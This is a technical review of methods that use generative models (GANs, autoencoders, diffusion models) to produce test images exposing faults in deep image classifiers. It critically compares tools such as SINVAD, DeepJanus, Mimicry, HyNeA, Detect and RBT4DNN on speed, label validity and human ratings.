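Overall, 44 percent of the 1,600 tests showed the expected change. The search's loss depends only on the classifier's output, not on any of these features, which makes the high figures for sky and colour more convincing. The researchers give two possible explanations for the low figures. A network may have learned some other feature that happened to accompany the intended one, or the generator may be bad at making the change. The generator readily removed leaves from around oranges but rarely added any around lemons, probably because it had seldom produced lemons with leaves.

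The researchers decided by eye whether a feature had changed, and they knew which feature to look for. They acknowledge that these judgments are subjective and published many examples so that readers could judge for themselves. They also argue that their main conclusion would hold even if their judgments were biased, because the method clearly detects the faults some of the time.

That reply addresses lenient judging but not chance. Skies and colours may also change when the search attacks a network without the fault, especially if the generator associates volcanoes with dull colours. Comparing a faulty network with a sound one on the same pair of classes would help show whether the fault causes the changes, but the published percentages include no such control.

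Dunn and colleagues give existing methods a detection rate of 0 percent, a figure they inferred from how those methods work rather than measured. A pixel change too small to notice can't turn a clear sky cloudy, and a tool that adds the same artificial fog to every picture can't make a dog stick out its tongue. The argument is sound for these two kinds of test if detection means that a person can see the relevant feature change.

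The argument is weaker if detection means finding that the classifier relies on the wrong feature. The background-hiding test by Tian and colleagues could well reveal that a network recognises castles by something outside the building, although it wouldn't show that clouds were the cause. The search by Song and colleagues could also change a sky, given a suitable generator. Dunn and colleagues respond to the example of Song's search that changing only the generator's input gives access to fewer features than changing its layers. That supports a higher detection rate for changing the layers, but it doesn't show that other methods would detect nothing.

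The lemons point to a more general limit. A generator can't show what it never learned, and adversarial networks are known for such gaps, called dropped modes. If BigGAN never draws a castle at night, no search through its layers is likely to reveal that a classifier fails on castles at night. Dunn and colleagues reply that the generator has to cover only enough variety to reveal some faults, and that testers can replace it with a better one. This supports using the method to find faults, but a classifier that passes may still have faults that the generator's images can't reveal. In the 2020 study, Dunn and colleagues warned that testers must not rely on the method alone, and doubted that a generator could represent every relevant kind of variation, even in principle.

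They are less concerned about unrealistic images. If a classifier recognises an odd-looking palace but outputs "castle" when clouds are added, it is using the wrong feature, even if the picture looks artificial. This fits the distinction between validity and realism, as long as people can still recognise the palace.

### Tests against EfficientNet-B4

Dunn and colleagues also tested EfficientNet-B4, one of the most accurate ImageNet classifiers available at the time, without adding any fault. With the same eight pairs of classes, they obtained at least 200 failing tests per pair. This time they found no simple rule in the images, such as "cloudy means castle". The researchers conclude that the network relies largely on features that don't correspond to human concepts. That is plausible, but a tester who can't see why the network labels a palace a "castle" learns little about how to fix it.

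To support their claim that these failures differ from those that pixel searches find, the researchers first compared 1,000 seeds with the finished tests. Every test lay far outside the usual pixel bounds, and in many at least one pixel had changed almost completely. A pixel search within those bounds could not have produced these images, but it could still have found the same faults through other images, so the researchers also ran a transfer experiment.

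Failing tests made against one classifier were run on two ResNet-50 networks that had been adversarially trained against pixel changes. If such training repairs the faults that made a test fail, these networks should label the test image correctly.

| Tests made against | Robust network trained with | Accuracy on pixel tests | Accuracy on generated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | l2 bound | 56% | 27% |
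| EfficientNet-B4 | l-infinity bound | 53% | 24% |
| ResNet-50 | l2 bound | 36% | 25% |
| ResNet-50 | l-infinity bound | 32% | 22% |

The pixel tests made against EfficientNet-B4 had almost no effect on the robust networks. Dunn and colleagues list accuracies of 57.9 and 55.5 percent on ordinary ImageNet images for networks from the same two sources, barely above the 56 and 53 percent in the table. The generated tests still caused many errors, which the researchers take as evidence of a different kind of fault.

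Wrong labels could account for part of the difference, because a robust network loses a point when it correctly labels a picture whose class has changed. If the generated tests were no harder than the pixel tests apart from their wrong labels, a score of 56 percent would fall to about 45 with 80 percent of the labels right, and to about 32 with only 58 percent right, as in the calculation without a vote on the seeds. The actual score was 27, so some difference remains in both cases, but it may be much smaller than the 29 points in the table.

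The tests against the ordinary ResNet-50 are weaker evidence. The pixel tests here also caused many errors in the robust networks, probably because all three networks have the same design, as the researchers suggest. The gap shrinks to 11 and 10 points. By the same calculation, wrong labels alone would reduce the 36 percent to between 21 and 29 percent, a range that includes the measured 25 percent.

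### Adversarial training and high-level changes

Dunn's doctoral thesis at Oxford, *Testing deep image classifiers using generative machine learning*, brings together the method that trains a generator and the one that alters its layers. It also reports that standard adversarial training makes classifiers worse at coping with changes in an object's position, orientation, shape or colour. The 2020 study had measured how large a change to the generator's layers was needed, on average, before each network gave a chosen wrong label. A higher number means a more robust network, and the numbers are comparable only within a column:

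| Classifier | Change to the first six layers | Change to the last six layers |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | 97 | 24 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 89 | 7.4 |
| ResNet-50 trained with an l2 bound | 33 | 141 |
| ResNet-50 trained with an l-infinity bound | 29 | 102 |

Adversarial training helped greatly against changes to the last layers, which affect fine details much as pixel changes do. But the adversarially trained networks failed under changes to the first layers that were about a third as large as those the ordinary networks withstood. These averages exclude images that the judges no longer assigned to the original class, so wrong labels are a smaller concern here than in the transfer experiment.

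Dunn and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks depend mostly on fine details such as texture. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore many of those details, so it depends more on large-scale features, some of which can be unreliable, such as the sky behind a castle. This explanation fits the results of Tramèr and colleagues on robust digit networks.

The robust networks were also less accurate on ordinary pictures, at 57.9 and 55.5 percent compared with 76.2 percent for the ordinary ResNet-50. Every network started from seeds that it had labelled correctly, but a less accurate classifier may have been closer to an error on those seeds, so part of the effect could come from lower accuracy. The effect also did not appear on MNIST, where adversarial training neither improved nor worsened robustness to changes in the early layers. The researchers attribute this to how little large-scale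 variety there is in small pictures of single digits.

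## Searching the space of generated images for errors

An accurate classifier gets most generated images right, so random sampling is a slow way to find failures. Byun and colleagues had to generate 300,256 random digit images to collect 1,000 apparent failures. Most generator-based tools therefore run a search in which they generate an image from a seed, read the classifier's scores, change the numbers that produced the image, and repeat until the classifier's output is wrong. The search over BigGAN's layers uses gradients to choose each change, so it needs access to the networks' internals. Many other tools need only the classifier's scores.

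### A genetic algorithm for latent vectors

A genetic algorithm keeps a group of candidates, called the population, and repeatedly replaces the worst with new combinations of the best. Maryam and colleagues applied the same algorithm to all three kinds of generative model. Each candidate is a latent vector z, and its fitness depends on the classifier's scores for the resulting image x:

fitness(x) = f_y(x) − (highest f_k(x) among all labels k other than y),

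where y is the expected label. The search tries to lower this number, and a negative value means that the classifier prefers a wrong label. It works like this:

1. Generate the seed's image. If the classifier's output isn't y, give up on this seed.
2. Make 25 candidates by mutating the seed's latent vector.
3. Generate an image from each candidate and compute its fitness.
4. If the lowest fitness is negative, return that image as a failure and stop.
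5. Keep the ten candidates with the lowest fitness.
6. Make 15 new candidates. For each one, pick two of the ten at random, cut both vectors at the same random position, and join the first part of one to the second part of the other (crossover). Then mutate the result.
7. Return to step 3, for up to 250 rounds.

Mutation adds noise to every number in the vector:

z_new = z + ε · δ,

where ε is a list of random numbers from a standard bell curve and δ is the step size. To set δ, the researchers generated 1,000 seeds per model and measured the range of their latent values. The high starting step is a thousandth of that range and the low one a ten-thousandth. If the values run from −4 to 4, the high step is 0.008, and one mutation moves a typical vector by less than 1 percent of its length.

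The program also doubles the step δ after each round that doesn't improve the best fitness, and resets it to its starting value after an improvement. Ten rounds in a row without improvement multiply δ by 1,024, so a stalled search can soon make large jumps.

Suppose the seed shows a 9, and the classifier gives 0.62 to 9 and 0.30 to 4, the next-highest score. The fitness is 0.62 − 0.30 = 0.32. A few rounds later, the classifier gives the best candidate's image 0.41 for 9 and 0.47 for 4. The fitness is now −0.06, so the search stops and returns the image.

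Like the pixel searches, this search doesn't check whether the image still shows a 9. It also stops at the first negative value, without requiring a margin between the two scores as the search by Dunn and colleagues does. At that point the classifier is often almost undecided, and a person may be undecided about the same image.

The main protection against unrecognisable images is clamping. After each mutation in step 6, the program moves any latent value outside the range observed during the generative model's training to the nearest end of that range. The researchers concluded from preliminary experiments that this was essential. But clamping treats each value separately. If the limits are −4 and 4, a vector of 100 values that all equal 4 passes, although it lies 40 units from the centre of the latent space. Vectors of 100 values drawn from a standard normal distribution usually lie about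 10 units from the centre.

With the diffusion model, the text prompt should also help preserve the label. The guidance scale controls how closely the image follows the prompt. Maryam and colleagues set it to 3.5 for making seeds and 1.4 during the search, and say this choice promotes adherence to the label during mutation. But they also say that a lower value loosens the connection to the prompt, so the label has less protection during the search.

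At the high step, the algorithm changed the classifier's output for 97 to 100 percent of the usable seeds with every generative model and image collection tested. Even the digit classifier, which was 99.46 percent accurate, failed on nearly every seed. A success rate this high is a poor measure of how good a classifier is. At the low step, success on digits varied more, from 4 of 99 seeds with the autoencoder and 8 of 99 with the adversarial network to 44 of 87 with the diffusion model. Many of the failing images were invalid or had lost their label, as a later section describes.

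### The cost of a failure

The published figures allow a rough estimate of the time per search. Multiplying the average number of rounds by 25 images per round and by the time to generate one image gives these results for the high step:

| Images | Autoencoder | Adversarial network | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.4 s | 1.9 s | 640 s |
| House numbers | 2.7 s | 1.7 s | 400 s |
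| CIFAR-10 | 1.2 s | 1.1 s | 670 s |
| ImageNet, "teddy bear" | 0.4 s | 14 s | 320 s |
| ImageNet, "pizza" | 0.8 s | 25 s | 610 s |

For "teddy bear", the autoencoder needed an average of 1.36 rounds to find failures, the adversarial network 26.38 and the diffusion model 6.63. The diffusion model needed a quarter as many rounds as the adversarial network, but each image took 1.95 seconds instead of 0.02. At the low step, the estimated time for the diffusion model rises to 39 minutes.

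These estimates assume that the computer generates one image at a time, but graphics processors can generate several at once, which would shorten the search. The estimates also leave out the time to run the classifier, and they may undercount each search by one round, because the counter in the published algorithm starts at zero. Adding that round raises the "teddy bear" figures to about 0.7 seconds for the autoencoder and 370 seconds for the diffusion model.

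The autoencoder's speed is less useful than it looks. Out of 100 "teddy bear" seeds from each model, the classifier gave the expected label to only 14 of the autoencoder's images, compared with 85 from the adversarial network and 87 from the diffusion model. The autoencoder loses much of the detail in ImageNet photographs when it rebuilds them. Maryam and colleagues attribute the quick failures to a smooth latent space, in which small changes directly affect the image. Another possible reason is that the classifier was already unsure about these poor images.

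Preparing the generative model also takes time. For ImageNet, the researchers report 42 hours of training for the autoencoder and 15 days for the adversarial network. Adapting an existing Stable Diffusion model to the two ImageNet classes took only 30 minutes.

### SINVAD and the autoencoder's latent space

Tools differ in which numbers they change and in how they obtain the expected label. *SINVAD* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020) introduced a search over an autoencoder's latent vectors. The tester supplies labelled test images and an autoencoder trained on the same kind of images as the classifier. SINVAD encodes one of the test images as a latent vector and gives that image's label to every image the search makes from it.

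The first comparison was with a search over raw pixels, which reached the same target value as the latent search. The pixel search produced an image that looked like static, while the latent search produced a recognisable digit.

In their main experiment, an image's fitness is infinite if the classifier's output hasn't changed, and otherwise it is the distance between the new latent vector and the seed's. The search therefore looks for the smallest latent change that alters the output. But until a candidate alters it, all candidates have the same fitness, so fitness can't guide the search. The score difference used by Maryam and colleagues avoids this problem because it falls gradually as the wrong label's score rises relative to the correct label's.

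One of SINVAD's published example images could be either a 4 or a 9. Kang and colleagues wanted images close to the boundary between two classes, so the image met their goal, but it is invalid as a test with one expected label.

They also found a use for the search that depends less on individual labels. For each pair of digits, they counted how often the search turned an image of one digit into an image that the classifier labels as the other. Then they trained networks on data with some of the 0 and 1 labels mixed up. As they mixed up more labels, the success rate for this pair rose sooner than the error rate on ordinary test images. A tester could compare such rates without deciding whether every image is a fair test, but a generator that easily blends two digits would also raise the rate for that pair.

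### DeepJanus and vector drawings

DeepJanus, presented in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020), generates images by editing vector drawings instead of using a generative neural network. It converts each handwritten digit into a drawing that describes the strokes as smooth curves, each shaped by a few control points. It then moves one point at a time and converts the drawing back into a 28 by 28 image, so the result still looks like pen strokes.

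The expected label again comes from a labelled seed. The tester must also supply a way to turn the images into drawings, which is possible for digits but not for ImageNet photographs.

Each candidate in DeepJanus is a pair of similar images. The tool computes the score difference described above for both images and multiplies the two values. A negative product, such as that of 0.32 and −0.06, means the classifier is right about one image and wrong about the other. The tool keeps such pairs in an archive. It favours pairs whose images are close to each other but far from those already in the archive, to cover as much of the boundary as possible. For digits, each run used 100 pairs and 4,000 rounds.

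The researchers tested two versions of a network, with accuracies of 99.11 and 84.34 percent, and showed people 90 images that each version had misclassified. People recognised the seed's digit in 82 of the images that fooled the weaker network but in only 69 of those that fooled the better one, and they were much less confident about the second set. Only one person judged each image, but the difference matches the pattern in pixel searches, where the assumed label is less reliable for classifiers that are harder to fool.

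Riccio and Tonella rate a classifier highly if it starts to fail only on images that people also struggle to classify. This is a sensible way to compare classifiers, but it requires people to look at the images, because the search alone can't show whether a person would struggle with them.

### Mimicry and the boundary between two classes

*Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) describes Mimicry, a tool that blends two generated images. It uses StyleGAN, an adversarial network that turns a latent vector into a stack of layers before making the image. The first layers mostly control shape and perspective, the middle ones texture and finer structure, and the last ones colour.

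Mimicry asks StyleGAN for an image of a chosen class and checks that the classifier agrees. It then looks up the classifier's second most likely label and generates an image of that class too. If w_i is layer i of the first image and v_i the same layer of the second, the blended layer is

w_i′ = κ_i w_i + (1 − κ_i) v_i.

A genetic algorithm adjusts the weights κ_i. For example, a picture of a car could take its shape from a truck and keep its own colour. Detect, a later tool, also uses StyleGAN but changes individual features.

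The main goal is to make the classifier's scores for the two classes, p₁ and p₂, as equal as possible. Mimicry minimises

|p₁ − p₂| / (p₁ + p₂).

Scores of 0.62 and 0.30 give 0.35, and scores of 0.41 and 0.47 give 0.07. The ideal value is zero, so a finished image may lie on either side of the boundary and may not be a failure.

The tester supplies a StyleGAN that accepts class labels but does not supply labelled seeds. The expected label is the class requested for the first image. The tool assumes that its changes to the image preserve this class, but this assumption is weak because the tool deliberately adds features of another class.

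In a human study, about 20 people per image collection looked at ten images from each tool and selected every class they recognised. For Mimicry's digits, people recognised a valid digit in 97 percent of judgements, but the original digit in only 46 percent and the second class in 42 percent. For its ImageNet images, they recognised one of the ten classes offered in 71 percent, the original class in 19 percent and the second in 6 percent. People apparently often saw a class that was neither the original nor the second. They recognised the original ImageNet class somewhat more often in SINVAD's images, at 24 percent. Weißl and colleagues attribute this to SINVAD's tendency to blur a photograph without changing the object.

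Mimicry is slower than SINVAD, but its images came closer to the boundary, especially on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For 15,000 runs of the classifier, Mimicry took 79 seconds on digits and 413 seconds on ImageNet, compared with 3 and 8 seconds for SINVAD.

### CIT4DNN and combinations of latent ranges

A search guided by the classifier's scores may keep finding the same kind of image. In *CIT4DNN*, Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024) instead choose all the latent vectors in advance so that they cover the latent space evenly.

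CIT4DNN adapts combinatorial testing, a method for programs with many settings. It divides the possible values of each latent number into equally probable ranges. With nine latent numbers and 20 ranges for each, there are 20⁹ (512 billion) combinations. CIT4DNN covers only the combinations for every group of three numbers, each in at least one test. A group has 20³ = 8,000 combinations, so CIT4DNN needs at least 8,000 tests, but each test covers one combination for every group at once.

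CIT4DNN can also restrict the tests to rare images. Most random latent vectors lie at similar distances from the centre, so the tool selects vectors that are unusually close to it or far from it. This controls the vector as a whole, unlike clamping each number separately. The list of range combinations does not depend on the images, so a tester can reuse it with another autoencoder that has the same number of latent values.

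In the researchers' experiments, CIT4DNN detected 6.5 times as many failures as SINVAD and ran 90 times faster. It also covered nine times as many combinations, though it was built to maximise that number. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) criticises the tool for targeting rare inputs rather than a model's weaknesses, which those inputs may not expose. A single rare input may indeed expose none, but covering the latent space evenly makes the tests that pass more informative, whereas a search that stops at the first error reveals little about the rest of the space.

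CIT4DNN's images have no labels, because they don't start from a labelled picture and the autoencoder doesn't take a class as input. The tester therefore needs a way to judge the classifier's outputs as well as a good autoencoder. People could label the images, or the outputs could be compared with a second classifier's. Comparing classifiers is likely to be less reliable for rare images, because more of them may be unclear, and people may also find them hard to label.

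### HyNeA and a new network for every test

The genetic algorithm takes a lot of compute with a diffusion model because it generates hundreds of images to find one failure. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to reduce that number. Its tool, HyNeA, leaves the diffusion model unchanged and steers it with a small additional network, which it trains anew for every test.

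The additional network starts as a copy of some of the diffusion model's layers. In simplified form, each step of the combined model is

z_j = F_j(z_{j−1}) + γ · G_j(z_{j−1} + c).

Here F_j is a fixed layer of the diffusion model, G_j is the trainable copy, and c is a signal computed from the classifier's output. The strength γ starts at zero, so the first image is the one the diffusion model would have made without the copy. Training then gradually increases the copy's influence.

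If x is the original image, x′ the new one and t a wrong label to aim for, the loss is

‖x′ − x‖₂ − log f_t(x′).

The first term of the loss penalises changes to the pixels, and the second falls as the classifier becomes more confident in the wrong label. HyNeA computes the gradient of this loss through the classifier and all the steps of the diffusion model, which takes a lot of memory. The search runs for at most 2,500 training steps and stops earlier if the output changes.

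HyNeA requires the tester to supply a trained diffusion model, a classifier that allows gradient calculations, and suitable learning rates, which set the size of the training steps. It doesn't need seed images or examples of failures. On ImageNet, the expected label is the class requested from the diffusion model, and the classifier must predict that class for the first image. For face attributes, the diffusion model takes no label, so HyNeA uses the classifier's output for the first face as the expected label. If the classifier wrongly detects glasses on that face and its output later changes to no glasses, HyNeA counts the correction as a failure.

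The researchers compared HyNeA with Mimicry and with the genetic algorithm of Maryam and colleagues running on a diffusion model. They tested three ImageNet classifiers on ten classes, with ten tests per class from each tool. To make the comparison fairer, they gave Mimicry the same loss as HyNeA instead of its usual goal. The ranges in this table cover the three classifiers:

| | HyNeA | Mimicry | Genetic algorithm with diffusion |
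|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that changed the output | 100% | 82 to 95% | 100% |
| Average time per test | 64 to 98 s | 109 to 121 s | 190 to 213 s |
| Runs of the classifier per test | 17 to 25 | about 2,500 | 282 to 700 |
| Images that kept their label, according to people | 79% | 29% | 46% |
| Realism, according to people (0 to 1) | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

HyNeA needed only about 1 percent as many classifier runs as Mimicry, but each of its steps took almost four seconds because it had to calculate gradients through the whole diffusion process. Its time per test also varied widely. On faces, HyNeA averaged 221 seconds per test and Mimicry 52, but HyNeA changed the classifier's output in 100 percent of its tests, compared with just 1 percent for Mimicry.

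The tools differ more in their human ratings than in their running times. On ImageNet, HyNeA takes about 110 seconds per true failure, and each of the other tools takes about 440 seconds. These figures are the average time per test divided by the share of tests that changed the output and kept the label, assuming that the human ratings apply equally to all the tests.

The ratings come from a small study, however. Twenty people gave usable answers, and the study included 20 images each from HyNeA and Mimicry but only four from the genetic algorithm. Participants agreed with each other only moderately. The survey named the expected class and asked whether the image contained it, which may have made people more likely to find it than if they had chosen a label themselves. Even so, they did not confirm the label for about a fifth of HyNeA's images.

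The results also depend on the learning rate. With very small values, some ImageNet tests took up to 20 minutes. Larger values cut this to under about 200 seconds, but the largest values visibly damaged the images. Weissl and colleagues chose a separate range for each task by weighing running time against image quality. A tester with a new classifier or diffusion model would have to do the same.

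## Separating changes that should alter the label from those that should not

The rule that a generated image must keep its label fails when the generator can change the feature the classifier detects. Suppose a classifier detects whether the person in a photograph is wearing glasses. Its output should change if the generator removes the glasses, but not if the generator raises the person's eyebrows.

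A tester who chooses a transformation such as dimming knows beforehand whether it should change the label. A search through a latent space changes whatever affects the classifier's score, so the tester has to find out what changed before deciding what the output should be. Chen and colleagues built their tool Detect to do this automatically.

### Relevant, irrelevant and spurious features

A feature, in their terms, is something meaningful in the picture, such as glasses or lighting, that the tester can alter through the generator. Let φ be a feature and consider pairs of images x and x′ that differ only in φ. With O as the ideal oracle, the definitions are:

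- φ is task-relevant if O(x) ≠ O(x′) for at least one such pair.
- φ is task-irrelevant if O(x) = O(x′) for every such pair.
- φ is spurious if it is task-irrelevant and |F_t(x′) − F_t(x)| > τ for at least one such pair.

F_t(x) is the classifier's logit for class t, the raw score the network computes before converting it into a confidence. The tester chooses the threshold τ.

The feature-aware oracle tests irrelevant and relevant features differently. Changing an irrelevant feature should barely move the logit, so a shift larger than τ counts as a robustness failure. Changing a relevant feature may require a different output, so Detect searches for the point where the output changes and then obtains a new label for the image.

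One pair can prove a feature relevant, but no number of pairs can prove it irrelevant. Detect replaces O with a vision-language model, a program that answers written questions about images.

### From style channels to test images

Detect uses StyleGAN, the same kind of generator as Mimicry, but changes one style channel at a time. A style channel is a single number that adjusts one part of the generator's internal results, and the face generator has 9,088 of them. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) found in *StyleSpace Analysis* that many channels each control one visible detail, such as whether an ear is visible, its shape, or whether it has an earring. *Explaining in Style* (2021) had already searched style channels for the attributes that drive a classifier, using a generator trained together with that classifier. Detect uses a separately trained generator and adds the sorting by relevance.

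For the glasses task, the procedure is:

1. Generate a face from a random latent vector and record the classifier's logit.
2. Estimate how strongly each channel affects the logit, using the gradient averaged over ten slightly noisy copies of the channel values. Keep the 15 most sensitive channels in each early and middle layer and the top five in each of the finest layers.
3. Change one of these channels by a fixed step of 10, in the direction that makes the classifier less confident in its output. Keep the channel if the logit moves by more than τ.
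4. Show the vision-language model the original face, the changed face and a map of the differences, and ask whether glasses have appeared or disappeared. Repeat this for several faces and take a majority vote to decide whether the channel is relevant or spurious.
5. For each relevant channel, search for the smallest step that changes the classifier's output. Ask the vision-language model whether the person in the resulting image is wearing glasses, with "ambiguous" as a permitted answer.

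In the main experiment on spurious features, the threshold τ was 40 percent of the original logit's size. Suppose the logit for a face with glasses is 5, so τ is 2. If changing one channel lowers the logit to 2.8, the drop of 2.2 exceeds τ. The channel is spurious if the glasses are still there and only the eyebrows have moved, but relevant if the glasses are gone.

The gradient makes the search practical. Without it, the tool has to change all 9,088 channels one by one, which took 140 seconds per face and lowered the logit by an average of 0.06. With the averaged gradient, the search took 5.8 seconds per face and lowered the logit by an average of 0.58.

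### Results on faces, dogs and cars

Chen and colleagues tested two networks on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes. They trained every layer of ResNet50 on these faces, but only the last layers of SWAG, leaving the rest unchanged. ResNet50 was 99.70 percent accurate on glasses, and SWAG was 99.17 percent accurate. The researchers also tested a classifier of 78 dog breeds, which was 87.9 percent accurate, and the car detector YOLOv8.

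They compared Detect with Mimicry on 50 starting images per task. Similarity in this table runs up to 1 for an unchanged image, and a smaller distance means that the test lies closer to the point where the classifier's output changes:

| Task | Tool | Average time | Similarity to the original | Distance from the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | Detect | 1.3 s | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| Glasses | Mimicry | 96.8 s | 0.42 | 3.00 |
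| Gender | Detect | 1.3 s | 0.67 | 2.44 |
| Gender | Detect without the relevance step | 3.8 s | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Gender | Mimicry | 96.3 s | 0.42 | 1.87 |
| Cars | Detect without the relevance step | 3.2 s | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Cars | Mimicry | 51.0 s | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Dog breeds | Detect without the relevance step | 3.7 s | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Dog breeds | Mimicry | 12.3 s | 0.16 | 0.42 |

The times for glasses and gender seem to leave out the search for sensitive channels, which took 5.8 seconds in the earlier experiment. Even with that added, Detect would be more than ten times as fast as Mimicry on faces, though only slightly faster on dogs.

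The rows for dogs and cars don't test the feature-aware oracle, because Chen and colleagues skipped the relevance step for both. For dog breeds, they skipped it because a general vision-language model can't reliably judge such fine distinctions. For cars, they skipped it because their generator produces only cars, so no feature it can change should affect whether the detector finds one. For gender classification, which depends on the whole face, the relevance step made the results worse.

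In the search for spurious features, the team used 88 starting faces for each network and counted only channels that had a large effect on more than one face. This left 415 influential changes for ResNet50, of which 86 (21 percent) involved something other than the presence of glasses. For SWAG, the figure was 113 of 168 (67 percent). ResNet50 responded to eyebrow height, clothing and the style of the frames, and SWAG to face width, lighting and exposure. The two networks had almost the same accuracy, so accuracy alone would not have revealed these differences.

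The filter removed 133 of ResNet50's 548 influential changes from the comparison, but 356 of SWAG's 524, or about two thirds. The comparison is still good evidence that both networks respond to irrelevant features, but this imbalance makes it weaker evidence about which one does so more.

The researchers also tried SpRAy, an older method that groups heat maps of the pixels a network relies on. The maps repeatedly highlighted the area around the glasses, so it was unclear whether the network was using the glasses or something next to them. Generated pairs can settle such questions because they show what changed. *DocVCE* (2025), which edits scanned documents with a diffusion model, found that a classifier sometimes changed a document's label just because an identification number had appeared or disappeared.

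Chen and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet50 on a mixture of 80 percent original and 20 percent generated faces. Accuracy on held-out generated faces rose from 93.5 to 100 percent, and accuracy on ordinary faces stayed at 99.7 percent. The vision-language model had helped label the generated faces for both training and testing, so ResNet50 may partly have learned to reproduce that model's labels.

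### Mixed features, the threshold and the judge

The definitions assume that two images can differ in exactly one feature. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that no generator achieves this. They chose style channels because these had a published disentanglement score of 0.75, compared with 0.54 for the latent space that precedes them in StyleGAN. To obtain these scores, Wu and colleagues generated half a million faces, used automatic classifiers to label them for 31 attributes, and trained programs to predict the attributes from the latent values. The score is 1 if each channel helps to predict at most one attribute.

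A score of 0.75 doesn't mean that three quarters of the edits are clean. The score covers only faces and the attributes for which classifiers existed. In a second comparison on different images, the style channels scored 0.63.

Detect's own counts point to the same problem. The paper classifies 39 of SWAG's 60 selected channels as relevant and 56 as spurious, so at least 35 must be classified as both. For ResNet50, the overlap is at least 10 of 94. Under the definitions, no feature can be both, so a channel that removes glasses from one face and only alters the eyebrows on another isn't a single feature in the intended sense.

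When a change clearly affects the glasses and slightly affects something else, Chen and colleagues treat it as relevant and ignore the side effect. This avoids counting a classifier's response to missing glasses as an error, but it can hide a fault. If the eyebrows moved at the same time and the classifier responded to them, the tool would still record it as using the glasses.

A feature can also meet the threshold without changing the classifier's output. For a task with two answers, the usual conversion from logit to confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−F)). A drop in the logit from 5 to 3 is 40 percent, but it lowers the confidence only from 99.3 to 95.3 percent. For a face the classifier is less sure about, a drop from 0.5 to 0.3 is also 40 percent and lowers the confidence from 62 to 57 percent. The output stays the same in both cases. Because a feature counts as spurious if it moves the score enough,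 a tester looking for actual errors still has to check whether the output changed.

A threshold set as a percentage of the logit is even harder to interpret with many classes, because adding the same number to every logit changes the threshold without changing any of the confidences.

The vision-language model is the third input the tester has to trust. If it fails to notice that thin frames have vanished, Detect will record the classifier's correct response as reliance on a spurious feature. *EditInspector* (2025) found that such models are poor at judging text-guided image edits in general, but Detect uses them for a much narrower question, on which the better models mostly agreed with people.

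Mistakes of this kind can also harm retraining. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, trained a classifier to tell land birds from water birds, and randomly replaced the backgrounds of the training photographs so that it would not rely on them. When 5 percent of these photographs also showed the other kind of bird but kept the old label, accuracy on the hardest group of test images fell from 93.4 to 63.4 percent.

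### Generating images from a written requirement

A tester can avoid sorting features afterwards by first specifying what the image must contain and what the network must then do. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) uses requirements of the form "if precondition, then postcondition". One example, based on the Virginia traffic code, is that if a vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane, the driving network must not accelerate. Anything the precondition leaves out, such as the vehicle's colour or the weather, may vary freely.

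For each requirement, the method selects the training images that meet the precondition and uses them to adapt Flux, a text-to-image diffusion model. The tester then prompts the adapted model with the precondition and checks whether the network's output on the generated images meets the postcondition. The adaptation is necessary because Flux otherwise generated cars facing the wrong way and scenes from the wrong camera height.

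A postcondition can accept several labels instead of one. For ImageNet, one requirement is that a single real animal with feathers, wings, a beak and two legs must receive one of the 59 bird labels. A classifier passes even if it labels a pelican a goldfinch, so the oracle is unsound in Barr and colleagues' terms. But the generator doesn't have to produce one exact species for the test to be fair.

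Across 19 requirements for digits, faces and driving scenes, the images matched the text 91.9 percent of the time. The average was about 95 percent for faces with glasses and 82.3 percent for driving scenes. These figures are approximate because automatic classifiers judged the matches, and they also rejected some real photographs labelled as matching.

The match rate can be far lower among the failures. One driving requirement was that the car must accelerate if its light is green and no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in its lane. The researchers examined 30 of the failures and found that none matched the text, because every image had a vehicle within 10 metres. Not accelerating was therefore correct.

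Mozumder and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 11.3 percent for this requirement and below 11.5 percent for every requirement. These rates are shares of all tests, including those the network passed. For the green-light requirement, an estimated 100 percent of the failures were false positives. After the team removed training images with vehicles 16 to 25 metres ahead and adapted the generator again, only one test in 1,000 failed, and that failure was also a false positive.

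The failures on a requirement to slow down at a red or yellow light had a different cause. The network failed very often, but the red light in the images was far down the road, and the requirement had no distance limit. The researchers suggest adding one, such as 25 metres. Writing a requirement in words makes the oracle easy to read, but a careless condition will produce failures that give little information about the network.

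Three ImageNet classifiers passed between 93.7 and 99.5 percent of the tests for birds, hoofed animals, insects and snakes. On insects, the most common wrong labels shared by all three were "cardoon" and "daisy", and an example image shows a moth sitting on a daisy. This is the same ambiguity as the bucket and the baseball in the ImageNet benchmark. One of the classifiers also tended to label insects as ticks, which looks more like a true fault.

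### Editing images with written instructions

A tester can start with an existing picture and describe one change, instead of generating a whole new scene. *DILLEMA* (2025) captions the picture, has a language model alter the caption, and generates a new picture from the altered caption with the same layout as the original. *SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) edits the picture directly with Qwen-Image-Edit, a diffusion model that follows written instructions.

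The tester gives SeFaR a requirement and a tree of features that should not affect it. When the requirement is not to accelerate towards a nearby vehicle, these features include the vehicle's type, its colour and the background. The tool uses an image editor to change one feature, with instructions to leave everything else alone, and runs the network on the result. A vision-language model then compares the failing images with their originals and describes the differences. The tool groups similar descriptions and tests the most common ones separately. This process found "teal", a colour that was not in the original tree.

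The researchers tested a driving network, an obstacle detector from a NASA rover, and a network that finds big rocks on Mars. They started with 100 images per requirement and made ten edits of each image for every feature. Automatic checks found that an average of 93.4 percent of the edited images still met the precondition, ranging from 91.3 percent for driving scenes to 99.7 percent for Mars. The networks failed 16.3 percent of the tests, but this average leaves out several combinations of requirement and feature for which the first round of edits caused no failures.

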